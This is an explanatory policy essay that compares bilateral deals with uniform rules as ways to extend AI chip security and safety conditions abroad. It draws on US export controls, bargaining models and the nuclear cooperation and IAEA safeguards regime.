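# Bilateral deals and uniform rules as ways to spread AI safety requirements between countries

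## Bilateral deals, uniform rules and three tests for comparing them

Governments have two broad ways to influence how AI works in other countries. They can negotiate terms with one foreign government or buyer at a time, or they can write a single rule that applies to every country or company in its scope. Most of the experience with both methods comes from older fields such as nuclear trade, aviation and data protection. For AI, the main example so far is US export controls on advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run the strongest AI models. Much of the United States' influence over AI abroad comes from these controls.

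In 2026 the United States used both methods on the same chips. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian technology, gave the United Arab Emirates a rule of its own. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in the Federal Register, lets UAE government agencies and a short list of named companies receive the chips without a licence. The rule followed an AI cooperation framework that the two governments signed in May 2025 (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). In November BIS put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under one common licence requirement. It cited a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which controlled goods, or the use of them, pass to someone the rules forbid to have them (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*,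 2026).

A uniform rule can quickly lead to bilateral talks. Within days of the November rule, Singapore was discussing its details with US authorities, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted legitimate buyers to have access to the chips, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

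### Five terms

In a bilateral deal, two governments, or a government and one foreign buyer, negotiate terms that bind only them, such as an agreement between two countries to accept each other's driving licences. A uniform rule is a single text that applies the same criteria to every country or company in its scope, as a speed limit applies to every car on a road.

Uniform rules can be written by many states or by one. In a multilateral framework, many states agree on the text as a treaty, code or informal regime. International mail moves under rules of this kind. With a single-government rule, one state writes the text and applies it abroad through its control of a product or market. German carmakers, for example, must meet American safety standards to sell in the United States, although Germany had no vote on them. A mixed arrangement combines a common standard with country-by-country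 approval. For imported meat, the buying country often has one hygiene standard, and its officials decide for each exporting country whether the slaughterhouses there meet it.

A uniform rule therefore need not be multilateral. In January 2025 BIS issued the widest uniform rule yet written for AI chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed AI models "to any end user in any destination". No other government had to agree. A government can also scrap such a rule without other countries' consent.

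A rule's legal form can also be misleading. The UAE rule is formally a single-government rule, an ordinary American regulation, but it carries out an understanding with one partner and lists the beneficiaries by name, so it belongs with the bilateral deals. The November requirement is uniform within its scope, but BIS defined that scope by naming five countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more. Although all five face the same text, that doesn't show whether BIS chose them even-handedly.

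### Safety requirements and security requirements

The most basic demands a government might make of people who run AI in another country concern the data centre. They include physical security, which covers who can reach the machines, and cybersecurity, which covers who can get in over the network. Standards bodies are still working out what good practice looks like. In July, the US standards agency NIST published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The European standards body ETSI has a specification, TS 104 033, for platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it aims to protect models, datasets, training and the everyday running of models.

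A second demand is customer screening, or "know your customer", a phrase from banking. The operator finds out which company is renting its computers and who owns that company.

Governments may also want operators to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs become useful. As BIS explained in 2025, a model's design is often public or easy to reconstruct, so much of its value lies in the weights. Whoever has them can run the model. Developers also save checkpoints during long training runs to recover from crashes, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists checkpoint protection among the gaps in existing standards.

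Other demands concern the behaviour of the AI. A government may want developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, operators to report serious incidents, and a person to remain able to check or overrule the system where a mistake could hurt someone.

These demands fall into two kinds. A safety requirement is meant to stop an AI system causing harm, for example through testing, human oversight or incident reporting. A security requirement is meant to protect chips, models or data from theft, diversion or forbidden users. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws a similar line according to intent. A defence against accidents can fail completely against an enemy. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message, which noise on the line may garble by accident. A simple checksum will catch that, but an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose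 can recompute the checksum too, so Alice needs a secret key.

Usage is looser than this. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under "safety". They put incident response under security, but a duty to report incidents can serve either purpose, since a report may concern a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or a theft of model weights. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on rules for AI agents, sensibly suggests classifying such cases by the source of the risk rather than the wording of the constraint. Security also has to be defined more broadly to cover controls on the chip trade. A buyer who resells legally bought chips to an embargoed company has not attacked any computer, but the controls exist mainly to prevent such sales.

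By this sorting, most of the obligations that governments have so far spread through chip exports are security requirements. BIS has asked buyers to screen customers, block forbidden users and keep chips where they are. This focus on security follows from the law behind the controls, which BIS summarised in 2025 as a mandate to guard technologies that could pose a serious national security threat. In the same document, BIS quoted a presidential memorandum's warning that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent", but the controls dealt with where chips and weights could go and how well their holders guarded them.

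Security helps safety because a thief who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its developer's safeguards. But this help is limited, since even a perfectly guarded data centre can run a model that nobody has tested.

### How a chip sale gives one state a hold over data centres elsewhere

An export licence is government permission for a particular export, and it can carry conditions. The power to refuse one matters because operators need many advanced chips to train the strongest models, and American controls are not limited to chips shipped from the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, BIS also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing.

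Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for favoured partners and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A chip sale to a Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence if its parent company is headquartered in China, as BIS (2026) repeated to exporters in guidance of 31 May.

Then come the conditions. A rule of January 2026 on chips for China, in the Federal Register, shows what they can look like:

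- The buyer must use rigorous screening to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips have the capabilities stated in the application.
- The applicant must list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is.

Licensing each shipment separately is slow, so in 2024 BIS also created a way to approve whole data centres. An approved operator in a country to which chip exports need a licence can receive chips through a simpler process, again subject to security conditions.

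American rules still apply to chips after delivery. They cover re-export, meaning shipment from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a country. A data centre in Thailand may therefore need permission from the US government to sell its chips to a local firm.

Remote use is harder to control because a customer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without the chips ever moving. BIS (2026) gave this as its reason for the November rule, which extends the licence requirement to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later and, according to Morrison Foerster, even if its owner had no part in the original purchase.

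American officials can stop the next shipment of chips to a Malaysian data centre, though they cannot shut the centre down. An AI data centre that cannot buy new chips falls behind. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its government responded by telling the industry to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A US licence condition thus became a Malaysian government instruction to its own companies. The US has less influence over operators who can manage without American chips, and very little over models that people download and run on their own machines.

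### Consistency, verifiability and durability

**Consistency** means that recipients in similar positions have similar obligations. The practical way to check this is to compare the texts that two recipients signed, clause by clause: which chips or models they cover, what screening the operator must do, who may inspect, who is exempt, and when the permission expires.

Consistent terms need not have identical wording, but any difference should follow from a criterion that the government writing them has stated and applies to everybody. For example, it may be fair to give different terms to a country whose customs officers regularly catch smugglers and one that barely looks for them. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS named its criteria: the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power or the performance of the model, and the security requirements that the recipient accepted. Companies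 that want to join the UAE list are judged case by case on American security and foreign policy interests, including their compliance record. An outsider could compare compliance records across applicants, but "foreign policy interests" could justify almost any difference. If governments keep the terms secret, outsiders can't make the comparison, so the result of the test is "unknown" rather than "consistent".

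**Verifiability** is whether someone other than the obliged party can check compliance, and with what access. Signs of it are a named inspector, a right to enter the site or see the records, and publication of both the text and the results. Self-certification by the operator fails the test. The laboratory check in the January 2026 rule passes, but only for what the chips can do before they leave, not for who logs in a year later. An official on site has a better chance of catching that. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, whose usefulness depends on what the officer is allowed to see. Inspectors also need a standard to inspect against, and data-centre standards are unfinished.

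*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology that a major commercial provider already runs. Ansari found none of them adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater who re-scored seven of them agreed exactly on five. If Ansari is right, software checks suit a cooperative company, but an agreement that must hold against an unwilling government will probably need inspectors with a legal right of access. Ansari treats bilateral and multilateral agreements as a single case because either kind lets states share certification bodies. Treating them alike is reasonable for the technology, but it leaves open which states get to see the results.

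**Durability** is whether an obligation survives court rulings, changes of government and loss of bargaining power. Evidence of durability is the easiest to collect and includes years in force, amendments, and what ended the obligation. Amendments need some interpretation because frequent changes may mean that officials are keeping up with the technology or that they are giving in to the latest complaint. Bargaining power can also weaken without any breach, for instance when a rival supplier starts to offer chips with no conditions.

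A rule's formal dates can overstate how long it applied in practice. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, though it was formally in effect for 22 months, from 13 January 2025 until BIS rescinded it in November 2026. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May, under a new president, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. An older and narrower requirement lasted longer in practice. In 2023 BIS began to require a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries. That requirement stayed in force after the change of government, and in the May 2026 guidance BIS told exporters to keep applying for licences under it.

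## How bargaining one country at a time changes the terms

How strict a deal can be depends on what each side would do without it. A government that wants American chips will accept security conditions as long as the chips, even with those conditions, are worth more to it than its best alternative. The seller can push each buyer to that limit in separate talks, but has to choose one level of strictness for everybody under a uniform rule.

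Suppose two buyers, A and B, both value American chips at 10. A can get chips from a rival supplier that are worth 7 to it, while B's best alternative, perhaps making do with older machines, is worth only 2. Safeguards such as customer screening and inspections make the American chips worth less to a buyer because they cost money and limit its freedom. A will therefore accept safeguards that reduce the chips' value to it by up to 3, and B will accept a reduction of up to 8, since each would do better with its alternative beyond that point.

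| American terms | Safeguards on A | Safeguards on B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate deals | 3 | 8 |
| Uniform rule at 5 | None: A buys from the rival | 5 |
| Uniform rule at 3 | 3 | 3 |

The separate deals produce the most safeguards and keep both buyers, but they fail the consistency test. B carries almost three times A's burden for the same chips because it has nowhere else to buy them, not because it poses a greater risk. B may even be the more careful customer.

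### The price of treating buyers alike

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (Thompson and Verdier, 2014) formally models the choice between a single treaty and separate deals. One state, the founder, pays other states to join an arrangement, and some require larger payments than others. A single treaty offers every member the same payment, which has to be high enough for the most reluctant one, so the others get more than they needed. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". Separate deals avoid it, but the founder then has to negotiate, monitor and renegotiate each one.

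In the chip example, the member surplus takes the form of leniency. The uniform rule requires 3 units of safeguards, 5 fewer than B would have accepted, so B's member surplus is 5 units. If the United States values every unit equally, a second negotiation is worthwhile as long as its burden is equivalent to less than 5 units.

The main argument for multilateral treaties is often that they require less negotiation. Thompson and Verdier point out that 100 countries would need 4,950 agreements if every pair made its own. Deals over chips would number at most 100, because a country that controls the supply needs only one per buyer. It can also reuse a template, as rich countries do with their model investment treaties.

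Separate deals face a bigger difficulty, since the seller may not know the buyers' alternatives. B then has reason to claim that it also has an offer from the rival. If American negotiators believe B, they settle with both buyers at 3, and the two negotiations achieve no more than one rule would have. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a single offer is better in these conditions, because a country gains nothing by lying about its costs when everyone gets the same terms.

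In the full model, the founder can also combine methods, offering a common treaty to countries that are easy to bring in, adding bilateral deals for harder cases, and leaving out those too hard to be worth bringing in. For example, the United States could leave A out by setting a uniform rule at 8. That rule would bind B as tightly as a separate deal would. Whether it is better than getting 3 from each buyer depends on how much harm A could do with unguarded chips.

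Thompson and Verdier find a mixture of bilateral bargaining and multilateral rules in the climate regime. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries different emissions targets. To get Japan, Canada and Russia to ratify, the European Union let them count extra carbon sinks, such as forests, towards their targets. Even so, only 38 countries took on binding targets. Verdier had already argued in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) that bilateral diplomacy can be an efficient part of a multilateral regime. *Shifting Design Paradigms* describes a newer combination in tax law, where a multilateral convention sets minimum standards on treaty abuse and dispute settlement but leaves the bilateral tax treaties in place.

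These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Thompson and Verdier relied on argument to rate each regime's costs as high or low. They admit that negotiating costs are very hard to measure.

### Why countries sign alone what they refuse together

Thompson and Verdier assume that the countries receiving an offer cannot organise a joint reply. The history of foreign investment shows what can happen when countries do organise one. In 1938, after Mexico took farms and oil properties from Americans, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull wrote that a government taking private property must provide "prompt, adequate, and effective" payment. This became known as the Hull Rule and was part of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty because they generally follow it and believe they must.

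After the Second World War, poorer countries, many of them former colonies, attacked the Hull Rule at the United Nations. In 1973 the General Assembly voted 108 to 1 for a resolution on countries' sovereignty over their natural resources, and by the mid-1970s the rule had lost its force. Yet in the same years many of these governments were signing bilateral investment treaties that protected investors better than the Hull Rule had. Under such a treaty, an investor could take a government to binding arbitration for breaking a contract, even if the government had seized nothing. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first of these treaties in 1959, and by July 1996 there were 1,010.

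Andrew Guzman (1998), in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, explains investment treaties as a prisoner's dilemma among less developed countries (LDCs), in which each gains by signing although all would do better if none did. An investor who has built a factory cannot easily take it away, so the host government can later raise taxes or change the rules. Investors know this and hesitate to build. A government that signs a treaty can make a promise investors will believe, which draws investment away from neighbours that haven't signed. Once the neighbours sign too, the advantage disappears, and they all compete with tax breaks and looser regulation until most of the gain goes to the investor.

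Guzman also considers whether the poorer countries changed their minds, but rejects this because the two campaigns overlapped by years and the countries never announced a new view at the General Assembly. His own theory assumes that investors move readily from one poor country to another but do not readily abandon poor countries as a group. He defends this assumption as plausible but does not test it. If stricter terms set jointly by poor countries would have driven away much of the investment, the treaties may have helped the countries that signed them.

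Countries that want data centres compete in a similar way, since a company can often build in a neighbouring country instead. A government can compete by offering tighter security when American officials are choosing among buyers, and by asking less of a cloud company that is choosing among countries, as Guzman's hosts did with pollution controls and employment rules. A chip deal usually involves both choices, so separate bargaining may tighten the security requirements that American officials care about while weakening local safety requirements, such as testing, that they don't insist on.

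Guzman adds that countries reject a multilateral treaty when the alternative is no treaty, but may prefer a common text if they already have bilateral treaties. Buyers who resisted a uniform chip rule at the start could later come to want one.

### Keeping the buyers apart

Powerful states can make it harder for weaker ones to refuse terms together. Benvenisti and Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that powerful states deliberately keep international law divided into many narrow agreements. In a broad negotiation, a weak country might support another on fishing in return for help on patents, but separate agreements prevent such exchanges. They also create overlapping authorities that are hard to reconcile, and because the resulting system looks unplanned, powerful states escape blame for its faults.

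In *International Law in the Age of Bilateralism*, Eyal Benvenisti later restated the argument as a three-player game that he and Downs had taken from the political scientist Barry Weingast. A sovereign needs the support of at least one of two citizens to stay in power. The sovereign moves first and may violate the rights of one or both, and the violation fails only if both resist. If the game is played once, joint resistance is not a stable outcome. If it repeats endlessly, joint resistance can be stable, because a citizen may accept a loss now by resisting to prevent later abuses. But it is also stable for the sovereign and one citizen to exploit the other indefinitely. A sovereign who wants that outcome should keep the citizens from expecting many more rounds and from settling their differences.

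Benvenisti's example from trade is the renegotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2018 the United States reached a deal with Mexico, and Canada then had to make significant concessions to join. He finds the same pattern in China's Belt and Road Initiative, in which China deals separately with more than sixty partner countries.

Thompson and Verdier object to explanations of this kind because, if powerful states always gained by dividing weaker ones, they would always do it, yet they have founded many multilateral bodies. Benvenisti answers that powerful states favour such bodies while they control the agenda and turn to separate deals when they lose that control. This fits the timing of recent American policy, but it is hard to test a theory that explains opposite choices by the same motive. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, found that dominant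 powers account for a disproportionate share of 77,000 agreements signed between 1800 and 2020. This is evidence that powerful states drive treaty-making, but it doesn't show that the other signatories were worse off as a result.

A country's signature does not show that the terms were good for it. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, cite the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to the consent people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system.

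### What separate deals do well

Weaker countries can still get better terms by bargaining alone. Gabriella Blum points out in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law* (2008) that a strong state may be more generous to one partner than it could be to fifty. The United States can open its markets further to Morocco in a bilateral agreement than in the World Trade Organization, where it would have to give every member the same access. A country whose help the stronger state especially needs, on immigration for instance, can demand more in return. This may be why Singapore approached American officials on its own about the November chip rule, although BIS had applied the same rule to four other countries.

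Blum also doubts that countries gain much by blocking a common treaty. At trade talks in Cancún in 2003, more than twenty poor countries together stopped a multilateral investment agreement. Richer governments then negotiated bilateral treaties with them one at a time, the sequence Guzman had described.

Two parties can often agree on more demanding obligations because they have fewer interests to reconcile and can trade concessions directly. Large conferences tend to produce vague standards, and a country can weaken a text and then not join. Blum gives the example of the United States, which narrowed the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court during the negotiations and then stayed out. This cannot happen in a two-party deal because the deal takes effect only if both accept it.

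Blum finds no general answer to whether bilateral or multilateral treaties are easier to verify. Some scholars expect better compliance with multilateral treaties, because a state risks its reputation with many others and inspection bodies are more common. Others expect two parties to detect and punish violations more easily, provided that neither is much stronger. There is little systematic evidence for either view, and in most chip deals one party is much stronger.

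Multilateral treaties are more durable because changing the text for everyone requires everyone's consent, but this also makes them slow to adapt to new technology. A bilateral chip deal is easier to update when new processors come out, and for the same reason it is easier for the stronger side to reopen. Benvenisti expects a world of such deals to be unequal, unpredictable and unstable.

### Promising a buyer the best terms

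A buyer who signs early may worry that a later buyer will get an easier deal. The seller can address this with a most-favourable-terms clause, which promises the early buyer terms as good as any later buyer receives. The United States gave the UAE such a clause in their nuclear cooperation agreement. According to Thompson and Verdier, the trade version, known as a most-favoured-nation clause, made countries more willing to negotiate bilaterally because later concessions to others could not undercut what they had won.

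In the chip example, suppose B signs first, at 8, and its deal includes the clause. If the United States then signs A at 3, B's safeguards also fall to 3. The total drops from 8 to 6, so a seller that counts only total safeguards would rather lose A. Blum is describing this effect when she writes that such principles make generous side deals difficult. Separate deals come close to a uniform rule, set at the level that the buyer with the best alternative will accept.

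In return, the seller can truthfully tell A that any concession would mean losing the stricter terms with B. That helps against a buyer who is bluffing, but a buyer whose alternative is really worth 7 will leave. The clause also depends on B being able to see A's terms, because otherwise B cannot know that it has a claim.

### When the rival supplier has conditions too

The example assumes, as Thompson and Verdier do, that a country that signs also complies. In practice, B could save 8 by secretly ignoring its safeguards, while A could save only 3, so the strictest separate deal needs the most inspection.

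It also leaves out the possibility that the terms change after a deal is made. Guzman's investors have to worry about what a host country will demand after they build a factory, and a chip buyer has the same worry about the United States. Suppose A builds a data centre around American chips and would lose 4 by switching. Its alternative is then worth 3 instead of 7, so American officials could tighten its safeguards from 3 to 7 before it would leave. A buyer who foresees this will ask for a binding promise or keep a second supplier.

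That second supplier matters more to the outcome than the choice between separate deals and a uniform rule. If the rival imposes safeguards that cost a buyer 3, its chips are worth only 4 to A, and A will accept American safeguards costing up to 6. B's limit is still 8 because its alternative does not involve the rival. A uniform rule at 5 now keeps both buyers and gives total protection of 10, nearly as much as the 11 that separate deals gave before (3 from A and 8 from B). The most-favourable-terms clause is also no longer an obstacle, because signing A at 6 lowers B to 6 but raises the total from 8 to 12.

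The rival is hard to persuade because it wins A's business by asking for nothing. Suppliers therefore face the same temptation to abandon a common position as Guzman's host countries, and exporters of nuclear and military technology formed groups to deal with it.

In 2026 Chinese chips are available abroad, so some buyers are in a position more like A's than B's. An offer's value depends on how many chips the supplier can deliver and how well the buyer's software runs on them, though even a modest offer helps a buyer like B bluff.

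Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further reduce American leverage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. A government that refuses American conditions on closed models therefore gives up about three months of progress, at least as benchmarks measure it. A supplier also cannot enforce new conditions on a downloaded copy by threatening to cut off access.

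Operators still need processors to run these models, so control over chips remains the stronger form of leverage. But they can run open models without an American AI company's help, which makes a rival's chips more useful. If that raises the value of A's alternative from 7 to 9, A will accept American safeguards only if they reduce the deal's value to A by no more than 1.

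## Nuclear cooperation agreements and international inspection

Nuclear trade is the longest-running case of suppliers attaching conditions to a dangerous technology they sell abroad. The United States has negotiated separately with each buyer of its reactors and fuel since the 1950s, but within uniform limits. A US statute sets minimum terms for every agreement, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses its own inspectors to check most countries against common standards.

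### The nine conditions of section 123

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act forbids major nuclear exports to a country until the two governments have concluded a cooperation agreement, usually called a 123 agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the requirement covers reactors, their critical components and certain nuclear materials. The statute, which appears on govinfo as *Cooperation with other nations*, lists what each agreement must contain. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) summarises the nine conditions:

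1. Exported material and equipment stay under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, in perpetuity.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those that use no American exports.
3. The partner uses nothing it receives for weapons or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or violates its IAEA safeguards agreement.
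5. The partner needs American consent to pass on material or classified data.
6. The partner keeps the material physically secure.
7. The partner needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material that it obtained or produced under the agreement.
8. The partner needs American approval for highly enriched uranium and plutonium from the same sources.
9. The conditions also cover material and facilities that result from the cooperation.

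The seventh condition concerns the two most dangerous steps in making fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, which can also go into either a reactor or a bomb. The law gives the United States a veto over these activities when they involve American exports or their products, but does not require a partner to renounce them.

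A president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve it. An agreement that contains all nine takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents effectively need two-thirds of both houses. An administration therefore has a strong reason to include all nine conditions.

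Negotiators can add different conditions to the minimum for each country. Since the early 2000s, the United States has usually asked partners to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Congress made this almost a tenth condition in a defence law for 2020. The law requires an administration to send Congress a report before it submits the required proliferation assessment for certain countries without a protocol. The Trump administration sent such a report for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

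### How inspection passed from the supplier to an international agency

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States wanted to share civilian nuclear technology. Congress changed the law the next year, and dozens of cooperation agreements followed. Buyers promised to use their reactors peacefully, and American officials had the right to visit, read the operating records and account for the fuel.

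The IAEA opened in 1957 with authority to carry out inspections at a government's request, but few governments asked at first. The agency had no general inspection rules until 1961, and those applied only to small reactors. In 1963, Japan and the United States agreed with the IAEA that its inspectors would take over inspections in Japan from the Americans. Other American partners made the same change over the following years, though Euratom, the western European nuclear body, kept its own inspectors.

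Buyers had several reasons to prefer IAEA inspectors to American ones. American inspectors worked for a foreign government and might carry commercial secrets home to a competitor. Under the IAEA, buyers had a vote in the agency, could refuse a particular inspector, and knew that their neighbours would face the same rules.

International inspection gave the United States more credibility, because other countries had little reason to believe an American report that an American ally was behaving well and were more likely to believe an international one. Common inspection also made it harder for a rival supplier to win customers by promising looser checks. To answer the complaint that inspection marked a country as inferior, the US government opened some of its own reactors to the IAEA, including a commercial power station in Massachusetts in 1964. This did not satisfy India, which objected that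 the system inspected buyers but not the great powers' weapons plants.

American negotiators kept a fallback. Their agreements typically allow the United States to apply its own safeguards again if the IAEA's lapse.

### What IAEA inspectors can see

Early IAEA inspections applied to particular shipments, so a country could have one reactor under safeguards and another outside them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country. More than 180 states now have comprehensive safeguards agreements.

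The core of the system is bookkeeping. For each site, inspectors calculate:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plutonium store that starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150 should hold 550. If inspectors measure 549, the one-kilogram difference may be due to theft or measurement error. To judge how much this matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a first bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

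The method is weaker at plants that handle large amounts. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and repeated visits.

Bookkeeping cannot detect material a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they regularly visited. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two undeclared locations in North Korea, which refused.

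The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Governments that accept it must report on nuclear research and relevant imports, and let inspectors into places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. Inspectors can also ask to visit undeclared sites and test for traces of nuclear material over a wide area. According to the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such measures, 144 states and Euratom have ratified a protocol.

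The Additional Protocol remains voluntary under the NPT. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal and suspended it in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal.

### Three agreements on enrichment and reprocessing

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it renounced enrichment and reprocessing at home, and the United States may end cooperation if the UAE starts either. American officials came to call this commitment the "gold standard", though many people use the term to include the Additional Protocol, which the UAE also accepted.

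The UAE obtained a promise in return. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agreed minute provides that the agreement's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other countries in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal and the UAE asks, the United States must consult about amending the agreement to match. This is weaker than the automatic clause in the bargaining example above, because a consultation can fail, but the UAE can still press its claim in public.

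India had never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Because it kept part of its programme outside IAEA inspection, it could not meet the second condition of section 123. Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to allow an exemption, and approved the cooperation agreement with India in 2008.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting countries, also had to exempt India from its ban on such sales, which it did in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards and to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its existing enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States also consented in advance to India reprocessing American-supplied fuel, provided that India built a dedicated plant under IAEA safeguards. India later signed an Additional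 Protocol, though critics consider it a weak one.

The deal gave American companies less than its supporters had promised. No US company has sold India a reactor since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association. The exemption also let India buy from all the other members of the suppliers' group.

Saudi Arabia's agreement came after more than a decade of talks, which had stalled because the kingdom rejected both the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025 produced a declaration that the nuclear negotiations were complete, along with approvals for advanced chips. Energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

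The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected it to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey had introduced a resolution to block it. On 2 December, The Express Tribune reported that a vote on the resolution was days away and that it was unlikely to pass (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026).

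The 30-year agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not commit the United States to supply enrichment technology. It sets up a two-year joint study, after which Saudi Arabia may enrich material covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing. It caps enrichment at 5 percent uranium-235, or 20 percent after another study. Most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is complete at 20 percent. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study finds against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. The relevant details may be in two side letters that remain confidential.

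Instead of the Additional Protocol, the American and Saudi governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which IAEA inspectors would carry out. Inspectors would have access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, but only at "covered sites" where the two countries cooperate. In an issue brief of November 2026, the Arms Control Association points out that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites or to centrifuge research that doesn't use nuclear material. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has described the arrangement more favourably, as "added layers of very stringent verification". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the agreement adds to ordinary safeguards only at the sites it covers.

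| | UAE (2009) | India (2008) | Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Banned at home | Existing plants stay; advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel in a dedicated plant | Enrichment possible after a joint study and written consent |
| IAEA access | All nuclear material, plus the Additional Protocol | Facilities that India lists as civilian, plus a narrower protocol | All nuclear material, plus extra access at covered sites |
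| Route through Congress | Takes effect unless Congress objects | Exemption and a vote to approve | Takes effect unless Congress objects |

### Why the regime needs both a treaty and bilateral deals

Daniel Verdier's 2008 study explains this mixture by much the same reasoning as his later model with Thompson. In that model, a founder offers a common treaty to easy cases, bargains separately with harder ones and leaves out the rest. Giving up nuclear weapons is a much greater sacrifice for some countries than for others. A country with no dangerous neighbours loses little by signing the NPT, and the treaty's standard benefits, such as help with civilian technology, are enough to persuade it to join.

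All these groups have historical examples. Most countries joined the NPT without any special payment. South Korea, which depended on American troops, ratified it in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to drop a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out.

Verdier's account explains why separate deals did not replace the treaty. The treaty gives the IAEA a right of access in countries where the United States has no reactor to sell, and American negotiators can require membership without designing an inspection system for each buyer. His theory fits India's later history less well. India remained outside the treaty and still obtained much of what members receive, which suggests that exclusion was negotiable rather than permanent. It also gave members reason to question what they had gained from their own restraint.

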